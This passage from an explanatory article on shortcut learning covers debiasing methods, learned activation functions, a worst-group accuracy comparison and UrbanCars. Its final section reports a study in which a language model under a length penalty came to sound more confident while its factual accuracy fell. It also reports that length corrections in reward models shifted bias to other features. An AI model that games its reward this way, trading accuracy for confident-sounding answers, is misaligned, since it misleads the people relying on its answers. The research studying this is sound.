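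To choose a head, a person labels the images on which the heads disagree most. One labeled image of a duck on a lawn can be enough to distinguish a head that uses only the bird from one that uses only the background. Lee and colleagues normally used 16 labels to choose between two heads. When the spurious feature matched the label in every training example, DivDis with four labels did better than two fine-tuning methods with 128 labels. A person could also choose without any new labels by looking at maps of the image regions that each head responds to.

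Training models to disagree tests for underspecification more thoroughly than changing the random seed, because it deliberately searches for different functions that fit the data. If the models cannot disagree without raising the training loss, that suggests few different functions fit, although the search may have missed some.

### Changing the bias itself

*Evading the Simplicity Bias* states that changing the architecture, training settings or random seed has no effect on simplicity bias. A later paper by the same lead author, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), found an exception in the activation function, which each hidden unit applies to its input. The study replaced the usual ReLU with a function made of straight segments between about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trains a network from new random weights with the function held fixed.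 An outer loop then adjusts the points to lower the trained network's loss on validation data.

One study tested learned activation functions on a ten-class version of MNIST-CIFAR, in which the digit and the photograph both predict the label. A fully connected network with ReLU units used only the digit, and its accuracy on the photographs was 10%, the chance level. The researchers then learned one activation function using validation images in which only the digit was informative, and another using images in which only the photograph was. Each function shifted the network towards the feature that was informative in its validation images, even though the training images and labels stayed the same.

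The network shifted only partly towards the photograph, and with long enough training it went back to relying mainly on the digit. Its accuracy on the photographs stayed below that of a network trained on data in which only the photographs were informative. The experiment is also a less clean test of inductive bias than group DRO, because a new activation function changes which functions the network can express. The information about which half to prefer came from the validation images, not the training data.

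Teney and colleagues used the same method to test where a preference for simple functions helps. For ordinary image classification, the learned activation functions were hardly better than ReLU, and those that started from ReLU came to resemble GELU, a smooth variant already in wide use. On 16 tabular datasets, where networks often do worse than decision trees, learned activation functions closed the gap. On modular addition, a standard task for studying small networks, networks learned about ten times as fast with them. The improvements outside image classification occurred alongside an increase in the complexity of the functions the networks computed, measured by how much a network's output rises and falls along a line between two training examples.

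The image tests used data from the same source as the training images, so they could not reveal shortcuts. Image tasks may also differ from one another, which *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) examines.

Changing the loss is less effective when several features each fit the training data perfectly. Spectral decoupling, a margin-control loss that improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, left accuracy at chance for the house numbers and vehicles in the four-tile collages. The digit alone can give every collage the same margin, so a loss that favours equal margins does not push the network to use another tile. On Waterbirds, some images break the background rule, so the same loss does push the network to use more than the background.

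### How the methods compare now

In 2026, Fazla and Hashemi compared their own method with others. In their method, they first train a network to exaggerate the shortcut by giving more weight to examples it already fits well. They then train a second network to predict what the first cannot, and use the losses of both to select a tenth of the training images. The final classifier is an ordinary network trained on that tenth. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. In this version of Colored MNIST, colour matches the label in 99.5% of the training images.

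| | Group labels used | Waterbirds | Colored MNIST | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, balanced classes | none | 81.2 | 56.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| Ordinary training, balanced groups | training, validation | 90.0 | 81.5 | 75.7 | 74.5 |
| Group DRO | training, validation | 91.4 | 58.7 | 74.1 | 71.3 |
| Just Train Twice | validation | 86.0 | 74.0 | – | – |
| Last-layer retraining | validation | 92.1 | 74.2 | 75.2 | 77.5 |
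| Random tenth, balanced groups | training | 92.7 | 71.7 | 70.1 | 84.0 |
| Fazla and Hashemi's selected tenth | none | 91.9 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 84.3 |

The best scores on Waterbirds are within about a point of each other, and Fazla and Hashemi copied several of them from other papers, so these scores do not establish a ranking. No older method is best on every dataset. Group DRO does well on Waterbirds but is only two points better than ordinary training on Colored MNIST. Using the selected tenth requires no group labels, but relies instead on the assumption that networks learn the shortcut first.

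Balancing the classes alone gives 81.2% on Waterbirds, while ordinary training scored between 60% and 73% in older experiments. Some of the improvement researchers credited to removing the shortcut may therefore come from correcting the shortage of waterbirds, although changes in training recipes may also explain part of the difference.

Balancing the groups as well raises worst-group accuracy by another nine points, and average accuracy does not fall (98.2% compared with 98.0%). The two classifiers perform about equally well on data like the training data but differ on the minority groups. This suggests that much of a pretrained network's reliance on the background in Waterbirds is due to underspecification.

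### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

Photographs can contain several shortcuts at once. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduces the UrbanCars dataset and reports that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut increases its reliance on others.

Adding a third signal to the two-number model shows how this can happen. Suppose the car has a signal of size 1, the accompanying object 2 and the background 3, and all three match the label throughout training. Their contributions to the margin grow in proportion to the squares of these sizes, which are 1, 4 and 9. If only the object is misleading, the classifier is still right, because 1 + 9 is more than 4. If we randomize the backgrounds in the training set, however, the background's contribution stays at zero and the object outweighs the car by 4 to 1. The classifier now gets every car with a misleading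 object wrong, including those it classified correctly before the change. A worst-group score with groups defined only by label and background would not reveal this failure if the object still matched the label in the validation images.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in training language models. Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train a language model to produce answers that score highly. Reward models tend to favour long answers, so developers try to correct for length.

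Lamparth and colleagues trained a language model with 3 billion weights on the reward model's score minus a penalty proportional to the length of the answer. They did four training runs with no penalty and four at each of two penalty strengths. With the stronger penalty, answers averaged 170 tokens (words or pieces of words), down from 204 with no penalty, as intended. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the change.

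The researchers interpret this as optimization pressure moving from length to confidence. They note that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models score answers without hedges as confident. However, the experiment left the reward model unchanged and only subtracted a penalty from its score. Shorter answers may also contain fewer hedges and show less working because they have less room for them, which could account for part of the result.

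Lamparth and colleagues make a theoretical argument similar to the one about held-out data. Developers usually check a correction on a fixed set of answers, where they can design the correction to remove the correlation between score and length. The language model then learns to produce different answers, and the corrected score may depend on their length or other features in new ways. The researchers prove that no metric computed only on the fixed set can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts reliance to another feature or removes useful information, even if the true quality of every answer in the set is known.

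Lamparth and colleagues also re-examined a published correction for length on five reward models. On one benchmark, it reduced the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same question, four of the five models now gave higher scores to shorter ones, and in three of these four the correlation with length was stronger than before the correction. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction by using the corrected score to train a model or select answers, then measuring correctness, length, confidence and flattery in the resulting answers. They surveyed 30 published works on such corrections, and none reports enough of this evidence to show that a bias was removed and not replaced.
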